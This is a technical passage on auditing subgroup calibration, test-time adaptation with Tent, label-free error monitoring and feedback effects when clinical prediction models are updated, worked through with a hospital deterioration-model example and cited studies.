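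Software can also miss groups that the records don't identify. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering images by a network's internal features may not reveal an unrecorded difference in how the images were taken, because training makes the network insensitive to such differences.

A lower AUROC for dialysis patients than for other patients isn't necessarily a sign of error. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups, because the groups contain different mixes of patients. Comparing two models on the same patients avoids this problem. To compare groups, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to match each group,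 for example in its distribution of risk scores. If the outcome rates still differ, the same score means a different risk in that group. Matching on the inputs instead can hide a bad model, because a model that is equally wrong for everyone with the same inputs would show no gap.

### How many cases a group needs

Suppose the adapted model gives everyone in a group a risk of $p_0$, but the true risk is $p_1$. For an 80% chance of detecting the error at the 5% level, the group needs about

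$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

cases. In the previous section, the intercept update hid group B's errors from the overall checks by giving everyone a risk of 12%, while group B's true risk was 30%. The table shows the number of cases needed to detect that error and a smaller one.

| True risk when the model predicts 12% | Cases needed from the group | Local cases needed if the group is a tenth of patients | Local cases needed when testing ten such groups |
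| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 33 | 330 | 520 |
| 17% | 363 | 3,630 | 6,040 |

The formula is approximate for 33 cases, because the model predicts only four outcomes among them. An exact test would need somewhat more cases.

If the hospital only recalibrates, its 500 test admissions include about 50 dialysis patients. That is enough to detect the larger error, provided the staff test only a few groups. If it fine-tunes, its 200 test admissions include about 20, and the chance of detecting the error falls to roughly 60%. If the true risk is 17%, neither test set is likely to reveal the error.

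A result that isn't significant can therefore be nearly uninformative. If three of 20 dialysis patients deteriorate, the 95% interval for their risk runs from about 5% to 36%, which includes both the model's prediction of 12% and a true risk of 30%.

### The pockets audit

A list of groups covers only those that someone thought of. *Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) shows that errors can cancel out even among predictions with similar confidence. In the confidence range where an image classifier looked best calibrated, its average confidence and accuracy differed by 0.6 percentage points. When the comparison was limited to each image and similar images in the same range, the difference averaged 4.1 points. Part of that difference may be noise, since small sets of images vary by chance and the measure counts a deviation in either direction as an error.

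The audit by Modenesi and colleagues searches for groups of similar cases, which they call pockets, and tests each one. It uses a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts patients into small final groups, called leaves, using a series of questions about their inputs.

1. Divide the data at random into 40% for developing models, 30% for learning the pockets and 30% for the audit. Keep all the cases from one patient or hospital in the same part.
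2. On the second part, train a forest of 200 trees to predict the outcome. Two patients are alike if they land in the same leaf in many trees. Inputs that don't help predict the outcome have little influence.
3. Link each patient to about 30 of the most similar patients, keep the links that are mutual, and divide the resulting network into pockets.
4. Freeze the rule that assigns new cases to pockets. A case that resembles no pocket stays unassigned.
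5. Apply the rule to the audit sample. In each pocket $c$, estimate the average error $\mu_c$, and, where needed, the difference in that error between two demographic groups.
6. Compute confidence intervals that hold jointly for all the pockets, and flag each pocket whose interval excludes zero.

The average error is

$$\mu_c = \mathbb{E}[f(X) - Y \mid C = c]$$

where $f(X)$ is the prediction, $Y$ the outcome and $C$ the pocket. If group B formed a pocket, $\mu_c$ after the intercept update would be −18 percentage points.

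For the joint intervals, the software repeatedly simulates results under the assumption that the average error in every group is zero. In each simulation, it divides each group's error by its standard error and records the largest ratio. The audit flags a group only if its observed ratio exceeds nearly all of these maxima. It tests only groups with at least 100 cases, at least 10 expected outcomes and at least 10 expected non-outcomes.

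When an error follows one strong predictor, a forest can spread it over several pockets. The audit therefore forms a second set of pockets by clustering patients on their inputs, with each input weighted by its regression coefficient. It tests both sets and applies a stricter standard to each.

Neither set of pockets depends on the model's errors, so a hospital can compare the original and adapted models on the same pockets.

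### Where the audit succeeded and where it lost

Modenesi and colleagues planted errors in simulated data and compared their audit with other ways of grouping the same cases. When the error affected only one demographic group within a region of the data, the audit located it better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse in one, and the remaining comparison was unclear. When the error affected everyone in a region, the audit did better than every available alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios, but in only eight when the errors were twice as large. The alternatives were fairly simple groupings, so the results don't show that the audit is better than published tools for finding failures.

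The audit did worse than a grouping learned from the model's own errors when the error depended on an input unrelated to the outcome, because the forest makes little use of such inputs. In one of these scenarios, the audit scored 0.43 out of 1 for locating the affected cases, while the grouping scored 0.75. This weakness is important for adapted models because, for example, a stamp on an X-ray may be unrelated to pneumonia at the local hospital and still mislead the model. A search based on the model's errors would probably work better for that kind of shortcut. The audit also did worse when risk was high at both ends of an input's range and the model was wrong at only one end.

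False alarms stayed near or below 5% when cases were independent. When the cases came from 150 units of unequal size with correlated patients, as in a study of many hospitals, the audit raised a false alarm about average error 9.1% of the time.

### Errors that cancel out in real predictions

The APACHE IVa score predicts whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. In an audit sample of 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals, it predicted 11.0% mortality, but 8.1% of patients died. The audit detected this overestimation in two groups. One contained mostly ventilated patients (21.2% predicted, 16.9% observed). The other contained half of all the stays, mostly those of low-risk patients, and its predicted mortality was more than twice the observed mortality (5.4% predicted, 2.4% observed). In a third group, of moderate-risk patients, predicted and observed mortality were close (5.7% and 5.4%).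 The audit could not test a fourth group, of neurological patients, because one hospital supplied more than a fifth of its stays.

A single correction would not suit all these patients. Lowering everyone's odds enough to fix the overall rate would reduce the moderate-risk prediction from 5.7%, which was nearly accurate, to about 4%, which would be too low. The low-risk prediction would still be too high. Modenesi and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because they added this analysis after seeing the audit sample. With a stricter standard for correlated patients, the error in the ventilated group would no longer be significant.

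*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and less money was spent on Black patients because access to care was unequal. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

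Modenesi and colleagues used synthetic data based on the original records. They used isotonic regression to convert the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. Overall, the predicted number nearly matched the observed number, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36. But the score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records. It overestimated illness by 0.19 to 0.72 conditions in the four healthier groups.

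The audit also separated two sources of the racial gap. About half of Black patients' records were in the underestimated pocket, compared with a third of White patients' records. Within that pocket, the score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. Correcting everyone in the pocket equally would address the first source but not the second. The audit flagged no pocket in either set for a model trained to predict illness instead of cost, although a small overall racial gap remained.

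Two recalibrated chest X-ray classifiers had no detectable overall error in predicting effusion, fluid around the lungs, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Both underestimated its frequency by 23 to 28 percentage points in a group containing 3% of the images. They overestimated it by 5 to 8 points in another group, mostly X-rays taken from front to back, as hospitals often do for patients who can't stand. The audit flagged no difference between women and men, but it couldn't test for local differences in groups containing 53% of the women's images and 41% of the men's. A hospital could find out whether recalibration created these errors or left them in place by running the original classifiers on the same groups.

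### Testing whether any group is badly calibrated

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, ask only whether any group exists for which the prediction is off by more than a chosen tolerance $\delta$. Answering yes or no requires less data than describing the group exactly. They test for predicted risks that are too low in the following way.

1. Use part of the data to train several models that predict how far the true risk exceeds the original prediction plus $\delta$.
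2. Sort the remaining cases by this predicted excess, largest first.
3. Go down the list and add up each case's actual excess, weighted by its predicted excess.
4. Compare the highest total with the totals from simulated outcomes in which every true risk equals the prediction plus $\delta$.

If the error models can detect a badly calibrated group, its cases come early in the list and the total rises steeply before it levels off or falls. Cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing.

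Feng and colleagues tried the test on a model that predicted death within a year at a San Francisco hospital. They used audit samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients and a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. The test detected underestimated risks in up to 100% of repeated samples, more than five times as often as the other methods. Further plots suggested that the affected patients were under 60 and had predicted risks above 40%.

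The mortality model was a random forest, and the best detector of its errors was usually a different type of model. In simulations too, random forests were poor at finding another forest's errors, because that forest had already captured most of the patterns that forests can find. A hospital auditing a fine-tuned network should probably include other types of model among its error detectors.

### Splitting patients by where the errors differ

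Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, propose an "unfairness tree", which describes the affected patients directly. The method sorts the patients by each input in turn and compares the running share of all observed outcomes with the running share of all predicted risk. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two. The software shuffles the patients 500 times to see how large this difference would be by chance. If any input is significant after correction for the number of inputs, the software splits the patients on the most significant one and repeats the process in each part.

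In the previous section's example, group B has 30 of the 120 outcomes, or 25%, but only 10% of the predicted risk, because everyone has the same prediction. An input that identified group B would give a difference of 15 percentage points both before and after the intercept update, so the update would not hide the failure from this test. But the test doesn't detect a model that overestimates everyone's risk by the same factor, because the shares of outcomes and predicted risk would still match.

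In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree split 4.8% of the time when there was no error. It detected the largest simulated miscalibration 94% of the time, but small errors much less often. Neher and Wolfson also applied it to six models that predict death after a heart attack, using data from a trial with 30,510 eligible patients. All six had similar AUROCs and generally good overall calibration, but one underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease.

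The tree selects groups whose errors look large, so its error estimates are probably exaggerated. Neher and Wolfson call the results exploratory and checked them on separate patients, where the overall pattern held up best for groups of at least 50. They also try to estimate what would have happened without treatment, which requires that no unrecorded factor affected both treatment and outcome.

| Method | Detects | Assumes | Misses |
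| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed groups | Average errors and changed decisions in known groups | Staff chose the groups before seeing the outcomes | Any group that isn't on the list |
| Pockets (Modenesi and colleagues) | Average errors in sets of similar patients | Large samples, and correct handling of correlated cases | Errors that cancel within a pocket or depend on inputs unrelated to the outcome |
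| Test for any group (Feng and colleagues) | The existence of an error above the tolerance | Independent cases, and an error model that can pick out the group | Groups the error models can't find, and an exact description of the group |
| Unfairness tree (Neher and Wolfson) | Combinations of inputs across which the error varies | Its adjustment for treatment is correct | Errors proportional to everyone's risk, and many small errors |

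### Choosing an audit for a small hospital

The hospital in the example has too little data to learn its own pockets. If it used half of its 500 test admissions to learn them and half to test them, at most two pockets could reach the minimum of 100 cases. A larger hospital that records the same inputs could share its frozen pockets. The small hospital could then test on all 500 admissions, although pockets learned elsewhere may fit its patients less well. Otherwise, the staff would do better to test a short list of groups, starting with kinds of patient the supplier left out of the source corpus.

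If an audit flags a group, the hospital can have a doctor review those patients' cases, recalibrate the model for them, or collect more of their cases for fine-tuning. The hospital needs outcomes from new cases to check whether the repair worked, because the flagged error may be partly due to chance, in which case it would shrink on new cases even without a repair.

All four methods compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so none can find an error when the records don't show the true outcome. For example, patients in group B deteriorated after moving to another hospital, and the first hospital's records didn't include this. To find such errors, the staff need outcomes from another source, such as the other hospital's records.

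## Adapting without labels and monitoring a model that has been changed

The audits in the previous section test the adapted model on past patients. After deployment, the hospital's patients and equipment can change again, and labels for new cases may arrive late or require a specialist to read each image. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, without waiting for labels. Most test-time methods change the model's weights, whereas estimating the local prevalence from unlabelled scores, as described earlier, corrects only its output.

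### How Tent works

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed one of the best-known methods. Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the new images are grainier. Tent needs only the model and the new images. It works on the network's normalization layers, which put each internal feature $x$ on a common scale and then stretch and shift it:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\,\bar{x} + \beta$$

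Normally, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the training data, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are weights the network learned. For each batch of new images, Tent replaces or updates all four in the following steps.

1. Compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch itself.
2. Predict the answers and measure the entropy of each prediction.
3. Change $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy. The new values apply from the next batch onwards.

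Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For probabilities $p_c$ over the possible answers, it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

This is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and highest when all answers are equally likely. For a batch of $n$ images, Tent therefore tries to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

over $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the weights. The true answers don't appear in this formula. Wang and colleagues justify it by showing that predictions with lower entropy were more often right, even on corrupted images.

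| Test images | Error, unadapted | Error, new $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | Error, Tent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, strongest corruption | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100, strongest corruption | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| Handwritten digits, after training on house numbers | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| House numbers, after training on handwritten digits | 71.3% | – | 79.8% |

On the corrupted images, most of the improvement came from recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which doesn't involve entropy. In the last row, the model was wrong most of the time before adaptation, and Tent made it worse.

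Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ can also do harm by itself. Suppose a feature averages 0 in the source corpus and a value of 2 indicates fluid around the lungs. If a batch comes from an intensive care unit where nearly everyone has fluid, the batch average is close to 2, and normalization moves these patients' values close to 0, so they look average. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) lists small batches and changes in how common each answer is among the known causes of failure.

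### Why confidence rises on wrong answers

With two possible answers, let $z$ be the log odds of the first answer and $p$ its probability. The derivative of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

A step that lowers the entropy therefore moves $z$ further from 0, which makes the model more confident in its current answer. The derivative of the ordinary training loss is $p-y$, which depends on the true outcome $y$, so a step that lowers that loss reduces confidence in a wrong answer. Tent can change $z$ only through weights that all images share, so an individual prediction may still become less confident. But each prediction's contribution to the update favours its current answer, whether or not that answer is right.

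As with the fine-tuned image classifier in the first section, fewer errors may then reach a radiologist. Suppose adaptation doubles the log odds of every prediction, and the hospital sends images with a confidence below 80% for review. The confidence of a wrong answer could rise from 70% to 84%, and the image would no longer be reviewed. A higher cut-off would solve the problem in this example, because doubling the log odds keeps the predictions in the same order, but the staff would need labelled cases to choose it. Real adaptation may also correct some of the errors, as it did in the first three rows of the table.

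Low confidence is already a poorer guide to errors under shift. Zhu and Zhang (2025) report in *TrustLoRA* that a CIFAR-10 classifier's wrong answers became harder to separate from its right ones by confidence as image corruption increased.

Minimizing entropy also makes it a less reliable warning sign of shift. Wang and colleagues found that a model's entropy rises with the level of corruption, so a hospital could use entropy to measure shift without labels. After adaptation, entropy may be low only because the method minimized it.

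This objective would be unsuitable for the deterioration model, because both groups of patients have predicted risks far below 50% and lowering the entropy would move those risks towards zero. For example, doubling the log odds would turn the dialysis patients' 5% into 0.3% and the other patients' 10% into 1.2%. The model would then predict 11 deteriorations among the thousand admissions, when 120 occurred. Wang and colleagues tested Tent on recognizing objects and digits and on labelling the parts of a street scene, where a confident answer is usually possible.

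### Collapse

A model that gives every image the same answer with complete confidence has zero entropy, just as a perfect model would. Wang and colleagues note that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by giving all the probability to the top answer. They adapt on batches to prevent this, but a large enough change in $\beta$ can still favour one answer for the whole batch.

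Errors can also build up gradually, because each update strengthens some wrong answers and the next update starts from the changed model. In their survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) warn that entropy minimization can accumulate errors this way. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) describe a similar loop in object detectors that train on their own predicted labels. Noisy labels distort the model's features, which then produce noisier labels.

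Schirmer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which performance fell after prolonged adaptation, sometimes to almost zero accuracy and often without warning. They also caused a collapse deliberately by applying Tent to ImageNet photographs with the mildest level of noise, at 400 times the learning rate that Wang and colleagues had used for ImageNet. After a few steps, the model put every image in the same class, which would give an accuracy of 0.1% with 1,000 equally common classes. The experiment confirms that Tent's objective allows collapse, but it can't show how soon collapse would occur at a normal learning rate.

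Researchers soon proposed remedies. Liang, He and Tan (2023) describe two of them in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*. EATA updates the model only on images for which its predictions have low entropy, and SAR also looks for weights around which the entropy changes little. CoTTA resets some randomly chosen weights to their original values during adaptation. Other researchers have studied when to reset the whole model.

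These remedies make collapse less likely, but they don't address confident errors. A filter that keeps only low-entropy cases would keep the dialysis patients, because a predicted risk of 5% has lower entropy than one of 10%. Resetting the model to its original weights would bring back the errors it made before adaptation.

### Monitoring the error rate with labels

A hospital that lets its model change needs an alarm that sounds when the error rate becomes unacceptable. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed one for a fixed model. It requires the true outcomes, but they can arrive late. Shifts that do little harm don't set it off, so a new scanner wouldn't trigger it unless the model also made more errors.

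Let $R_0$ be the model's error rate on the source distribution, $\varepsilon$ the increase that the hospital will tolerate, and $\bar R_t$ the average error rate over the first $t$ local cases. The alarm tests the hypothesis

$$H_0:\ \bar R_t \le R_0 + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t$$

against the alternative that the average exceeds this limit at some point. The staff don't know either error rate exactly, so they compute two bounds. $U$ is an upper confidence bound on $R_0$ from a labelled source sample. $L_t$ is a lower bound on $\bar R_t$, which the software recomputes as outcomes arrive. The alarm sounds when

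$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

$L_t$ can't be an ordinary confidence bound. Such a bound is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance, but a monitor checks again and again, and the risk of a false alarm adds up as it does when staff test many groups. $L_t$ therefore comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds wide enough that they are probably all correct at once:

$$P(L_t > \bar R_t \text{ for any } t) \le \delta_T$$

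If $U$ is wrong with probability at most $\delta_S$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. This is because, when the error rate is acceptable and both bounds are correct, $L_t \le \bar R_t \le R_0 + \varepsilon \le U + \varepsilon$, so the alarm does not go off.

This guarantee holds for any kind of shift if the loss is bounded and the cases are independent. Patients who return several times would violate the second condition. The guarantee also delays the alarm. If the model gets 44 of the first 200 labelled cases wrong, an ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound on the error rate is about 17%, while a standard confidence sequence gives a lower bound of about 13%. With a limit of 15%, the confidence sequence needs more cases to trigger the alarm.

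The running average can add a longer delay. Suppose the error rate is 10% for a year and then jumps to 22%, with the same number of cases each month. The average takes almost nine months to pass 15%. As a solution, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and sounding the alarm when any test rejects its hypothesis. Such a monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, so its users have to consider the average time until that happens.

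### Monitoring a changing model without labels

Schirmer and colleagues extend this method to test-time adaptation. They count the errors of whichever version of the model was in use at the time and compare them with the original model's error rate on source data. If labels are available, the guarantee against false alarms still holds.

Without labels, they use the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for error, which they call a proxy loss. The uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the model's top answer, and the monitor flags a case if it exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The error rate can then be written in terms of three shares of all cases:

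$$\text{errors} = \text{flagged} - \text{flagged but right} + \text{unflagged but wrong}$$

Without labels, the staff can observe only the first of these. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, averaged over time, the share of local cases that are flagged but right is no larger than the corresponding source share plus the share of local cases that are unflagged but wrong. It follows that

$$\text{local errors} \ge \text{flagged locally} - \text{flagged but right on source data}$$

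and the alarm sounds when a confidence sequence for the right-hand side exceeds the limit. An invented example with 1,000 cases in each row and a limit of 15% shows when this works, leaving sampling error aside.

| Situation | Flagged and wrong | Flagged but right | Unflagged but wrong | True error | Lower bound | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source data | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10% | 7% | No |
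| Model is unsure about its new errors | 210 | 50 | 30 | 24% | 21% | Yes |
| Model is unsure about many right answers | 70 | 200 | 30 | 10% | 22% | Yes, falsely |
| Model is confident about its new errors | 70 | 50 | 150 | 22% | 7% | No |

The third row violates the assumption. The fourth row satisfies it, but the alarm does not go off even though the error rate is 22%, because the guarantee limits only false alarms. Entropy minimization makes the situation in the fourth row more likely.

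A fixed threshold would soon stop working as Tent raised the model's confidence. The method therefore runs each adapted version of the model on 1,000 labelled source cases and chooses the threshold that best separates that version's wrong answers from its right ones. This corrects for a general rise in confidence, since the adapted model is more confident on source cases too. But source cases can't be used to detect confident errors on kinds of patients missing from the source data, such as the dialysis patients. A hospital that bought its model would also have to get the labelled source cases from the supplier. With only 100 labelled source cases, the alarm worked nearly as well, though it came slightly later under a gradual shift.

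### How well the label-free alarm worked

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods, including Tent, on several image streams. They set the alarm to sound when the error rate rose more than five percentage points above its original level, and allowed up to a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm. They repeated each test 20 times.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the error rate stayed below the limit and the alarm did not go off. With the strongest noise, it went off within 25 batches of 32 images for every method. The results were similar for school portraits, where a network trained on pictures from 1930 to 1969 classified gender in pictures from 1970 to 2013. On satellite images taken in later years than the training data, the error rate rose steadily but stayed below the limit, and the alarm did not go off.

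Simpler monitors did worse. One that treated the uncertainty as the error rate missed the rise in errors on the portraits for every adaptation method, and raised a false alarm on ordinary photographs for one method. The central assumption of Schirmer and colleagues' method mostly held, with small violations early in some streams. It failed throughout only for the unadapted model under the strongest noise, where the threshold never changed. A hospital that ran the unadapted model alongside the adapted one would therefore need a different label-free alarm for the unadapted model.

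The alarm also detected the deliberate collapse, which is surprising because the method relies on the collapsed model's own confidence. It probably succeeded because the collapsed model also got almost all of the labelled source cases wrong, so the best threshold flagged nearly everything. A failure confined to local patients would not change the source results, so those results would not help detect it.

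For two methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was a poor proxy and the alarm missed severe shifts. The distance between an image's features and the nearest class's typical features gave a tighter bound. The right proxy depends on the adaptation method, and checking a proxy's assumption requires labelled local cases. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the delays may be too long where late detection is harmful. Their shifts came from noise and the passage of time, so they didn't test whether the alarm detects confident errors in one small group.

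### Disagreement as a sign of failure

Another approach compares several models' answers instead of relying on one model's confidence. If models that do equally well on the source corpus disagree about a new patient, the source corpus doesn't determine how to classify such patients. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called D3M.

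1. Train the model with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over scores instead of a single set. Sampling from it gives many slightly different sets of answers.
2. Draw a batch of held-out source cases and 5,000 sets of answers. Record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. Do this for 1,000 batches.
3. Compute the same number for a batch of local cases, and raise an alarm if it exceeds 90% of the recorded values.

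The monitor needs no source data once it is in use, but someone has to train the special last layer first. The recorded values apply to only one version of the model, so the staff would also have to record new values after each adaptation.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to make a model worse. A heart disease model trained on patients in Cleveland and Hungary was applied to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, a CIFAR-10 model classified newly collected pictures, and a cancer model classified tissue slides from another hospital. The table gives the share of batches for which D3M raised an alarm.

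| Shift | 10 cases per batch | 20 cases | 50 cases | 200 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease, new places | 38% | 25% | 69% | 99% |
| New pictures | 40% | 45% | 74% | 99% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% |

An older method, Detectron, detected more of the small batches than D3M in most comparisons, but it needs the source data and retrains a model while it is in use. D3M's results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease with 50 cases.

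The figures are probably optimistic for a hospital, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that best detected the known failures, and a hospital doesn't know in advance what its failures will look like. They also counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on source data, but a hospital could check that rate itself.

The researchers also used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 performed about as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 did worse as the researchers added patients over 85, and both D3M and the methods they compared it with detected this. The oldest patients were almost ten times as likely to die, so a hospital could have noticed that change from patients' ages alone.

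### What no label-free method can detect

Suppose the dialysis unit starts sending patients to ordinary wards sooner after treatment. Their blood values at the time of prediction are the same as before, but 45% of patients now deteriorate, up from 30%. This is concept shift, which the earlier method for identifying shift in unlabelled images couldn't detect either.

Because the inputs and the model's scores look the same as before, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 10% still has only a 10% chance of raising an alarm. More patients or a better statistic would not increase that chance. The proof that D3M works therefore assumes that the rule relating inputs to the true answer is the same in the source corpus and at the new site.

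Some harmful changes that affect only the inputs are also hard to detect. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the alternative models can disagree at least as much on source patients as on local ones, the chance of detecting a harmful change is barely higher than the false alarm rate. Starting with a more accurate model makes this failure less likely.

### Resetting the baseline

Even with labels, staff can weaken an alarm by changing its baseline. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of 10% with a tolerance of five points, so the alarm sounds above 15%. The supplied model has a local error rate of 22%, so the alarm sounds, and the staff adapt the model until its error rate falls to 14%. If they then make 14% the baseline and keep the same tolerance, the alarm sounds only above 19%. The error rate can therefore rise to 19% without setting off the alarm, although the hospital would have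 rejected a model with that error rate at the start.

The limit can rise again with each update. If the error rate drifts up to 19% and a scheduled adaptation brings it down to 18%, a second reset moves the limit to 23%. The 22% error rate that first led the hospital to adapt the model would no longer trigger an alarm.

Resetting the baseline also delays any alarm that does sound. The table assumes that staff label 30 random cases a week from the time of the increase, that errors occur at exactly the stated rate, and that the monitor uses a standard confidence sequence with a 5% chance of error.

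| Local error rate | Limit | Labelled cases before the alarm | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 15% | About 70 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 22% | 15% | About 340 | 11 weeks |
| 19% | 15% | About 1,100 | 37 weeks |
| 22% | 19%, after the reset | About 2,400 | 80 weeks |

If the adaptation fails and the error rate returns to 22%, the hospital would find out in 11 weeks with the original limit and in about a year and a half with the new one.

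The higher limit also leaves more room for errors in a single group. Suppose the 14% comes from an error rate of 50% in a tenth of the patients and 10% in the rest. With a limit of 19%, the model could get every patient in the smaller group wrong without exceeding the limit. With the original 15%, the group's error rate could still rise to 60%, so the staff also need the group audits from the previous section.

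Schirmer and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the limit tied to the original model's error rate on source data. They reset only the thresholds that convert an adapted model's confidence into flags. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also works with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 15%, and then needs no labelled source data when local outcomes are available.

Changing the limit may be reasonable in some hospitals. If the local patients are harder to diagnose and the best available model has an error rate of 17%, an alarm set at 15% would keep sounding and the staff would learn to ignore it. The hospital may then decide that a model with 17% errors is still better than none. But clinicians should make that decision openly, after considering how the extra errors affect patients, and the limit shouldn't change automatically when someone updates the model. The staff can also add a second,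 stricter alarm to detect a rise in the error rate from the adapted model's 14%, as long as they keep the original one.

### Running the frozen model and labelling a random sample

The frozen copy of the original model should keep running silently on the same patients as the adapted one. If both get worse, the patients or the equipment have probably changed. If only the adapted model gets worse, the adaptation is the likely cause, and staff can go back to the frozen version. The entropy of the frozen model's predictions can also still be used to detect shift, because no update has pushed it down.

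The adapted and frozen models can be compared with few labels. Their error rates can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they give different answers. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the models disagree on 60 of 1,000 images. Their error rates then differ by at most six percentage points. If a radiologist reads those 60 images and finds the adapted model right on 45 and the frozen model right on 15, the adapted model made 30 fewer errors, an improvement of three percentage points. This comparison takes 60 labels instead of 1,000, but it doesn't identify the cases that both models get wrong, which could include the dialysis patients.

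To find those errors, the staff need labels for a random sample of all cases, because a sample of only the cases the model is uncertain about would miss the confident errors in the fourth row of the proxy example. In a random sample of 30 cases a week, only about three would be dialysis patients, so the hospital could sample that group more heavily and give each of its cases less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

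For X-rays, the radiologist should read the sampled images without seeing either model's answer, because seeing one might influence the label. For the deterioration model, the outcomes appear in the records within two days, and labelling costs almost nothing. However, once doctors act on the alerts, their actions will change some of the recorded outcomes.

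## When the local labels have been altered by the model's own use

Suppose fine-tuning has fixed the deterioration model, so it now correctly predicts a 30% risk for dialysis patients and 10% for everyone else. The hospital then switches on the alerts. A doctor sees any patient whose predicted risk is above 20%, and the treatment that follows halves that patient's risk. As a result, 15 of the next hundred dialysis patients deteriorate instead of 30.

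The alerts are working, but in the records their effect looks like a model error. The model predicted 30 deteriorations among dialysis patients and 15 occurred, so a group audit would flag it for overestimating their risk. The staff update the model on the latest thousand admissions, and it learns a risk of 15% for dialysis patients. It now predicts 15 deteriorations among them and 90 among the other 900, matching the recorded numbers. It would look equally well calibrated on held-out admissions from the same months, and better than the version it replaces. But at 15% no dialysis patient triggers an alert, so none gets the early treatment and their risk returns to 30%.

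| Period of 1,000 admissions | Prediction for dialysis patients | Alert? | Deteriorations among 100 dialysis patients | Risk that the next update learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the alerts | – | No | 30 | 30% |
| First | 30% | Yes | 15 | 15% |
| Second | 15% | No | 30 | 30% |
| Third | 30% | Yes | 15 | 15% |

Every version fits the data used to update it and is off by a factor of two in the next period. If the staff update the model after each period, an average of 22.5 dialysis patients per thousand admissions deteriorate, compared with 15 if they leave it alone. The first update also brings back the local failure that fine-tuning had repaired.

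In terms of inputs and outcomes, this is concept shift, because the same blood values now go with a different risk. But the disease hasn't changed, and the shift would disappear if the hospital switched off the alerts.

### What repeated updating does

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) use the term "naive updating" for replacing the old model with one fitted to the latest data. In their framework, the software computes a score from a patient's inputs, doctors may then intervene, and the outcome follows. Doctors can change some inputs, such as a drug, but not others, such as age, and they may also change things that nobody records.

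A model $\rho_0$ fitted before any score is in use estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the risk under ordinary care. Its replacement $\rho_1$ estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \text{do}(\rho_0)]$$

where $\text{do}(\rho_0)$ means computing the old score and giving it to doctors. The hospital needs the risk without an alert to decide whom to treat, but its new data contain the risk with one.

The distortion can affect a single input variable. In an example from Liley and colleagues, doctors take patients off a drug because a model shows that it raises the risk of emergency admission. A new model fitted to the drugs recorded before this change and the admissions that followed it would underestimate the drug's danger. Staff who checked which coefficients had changed, as an earlier section suggested, might conclude that the drug had become safer.

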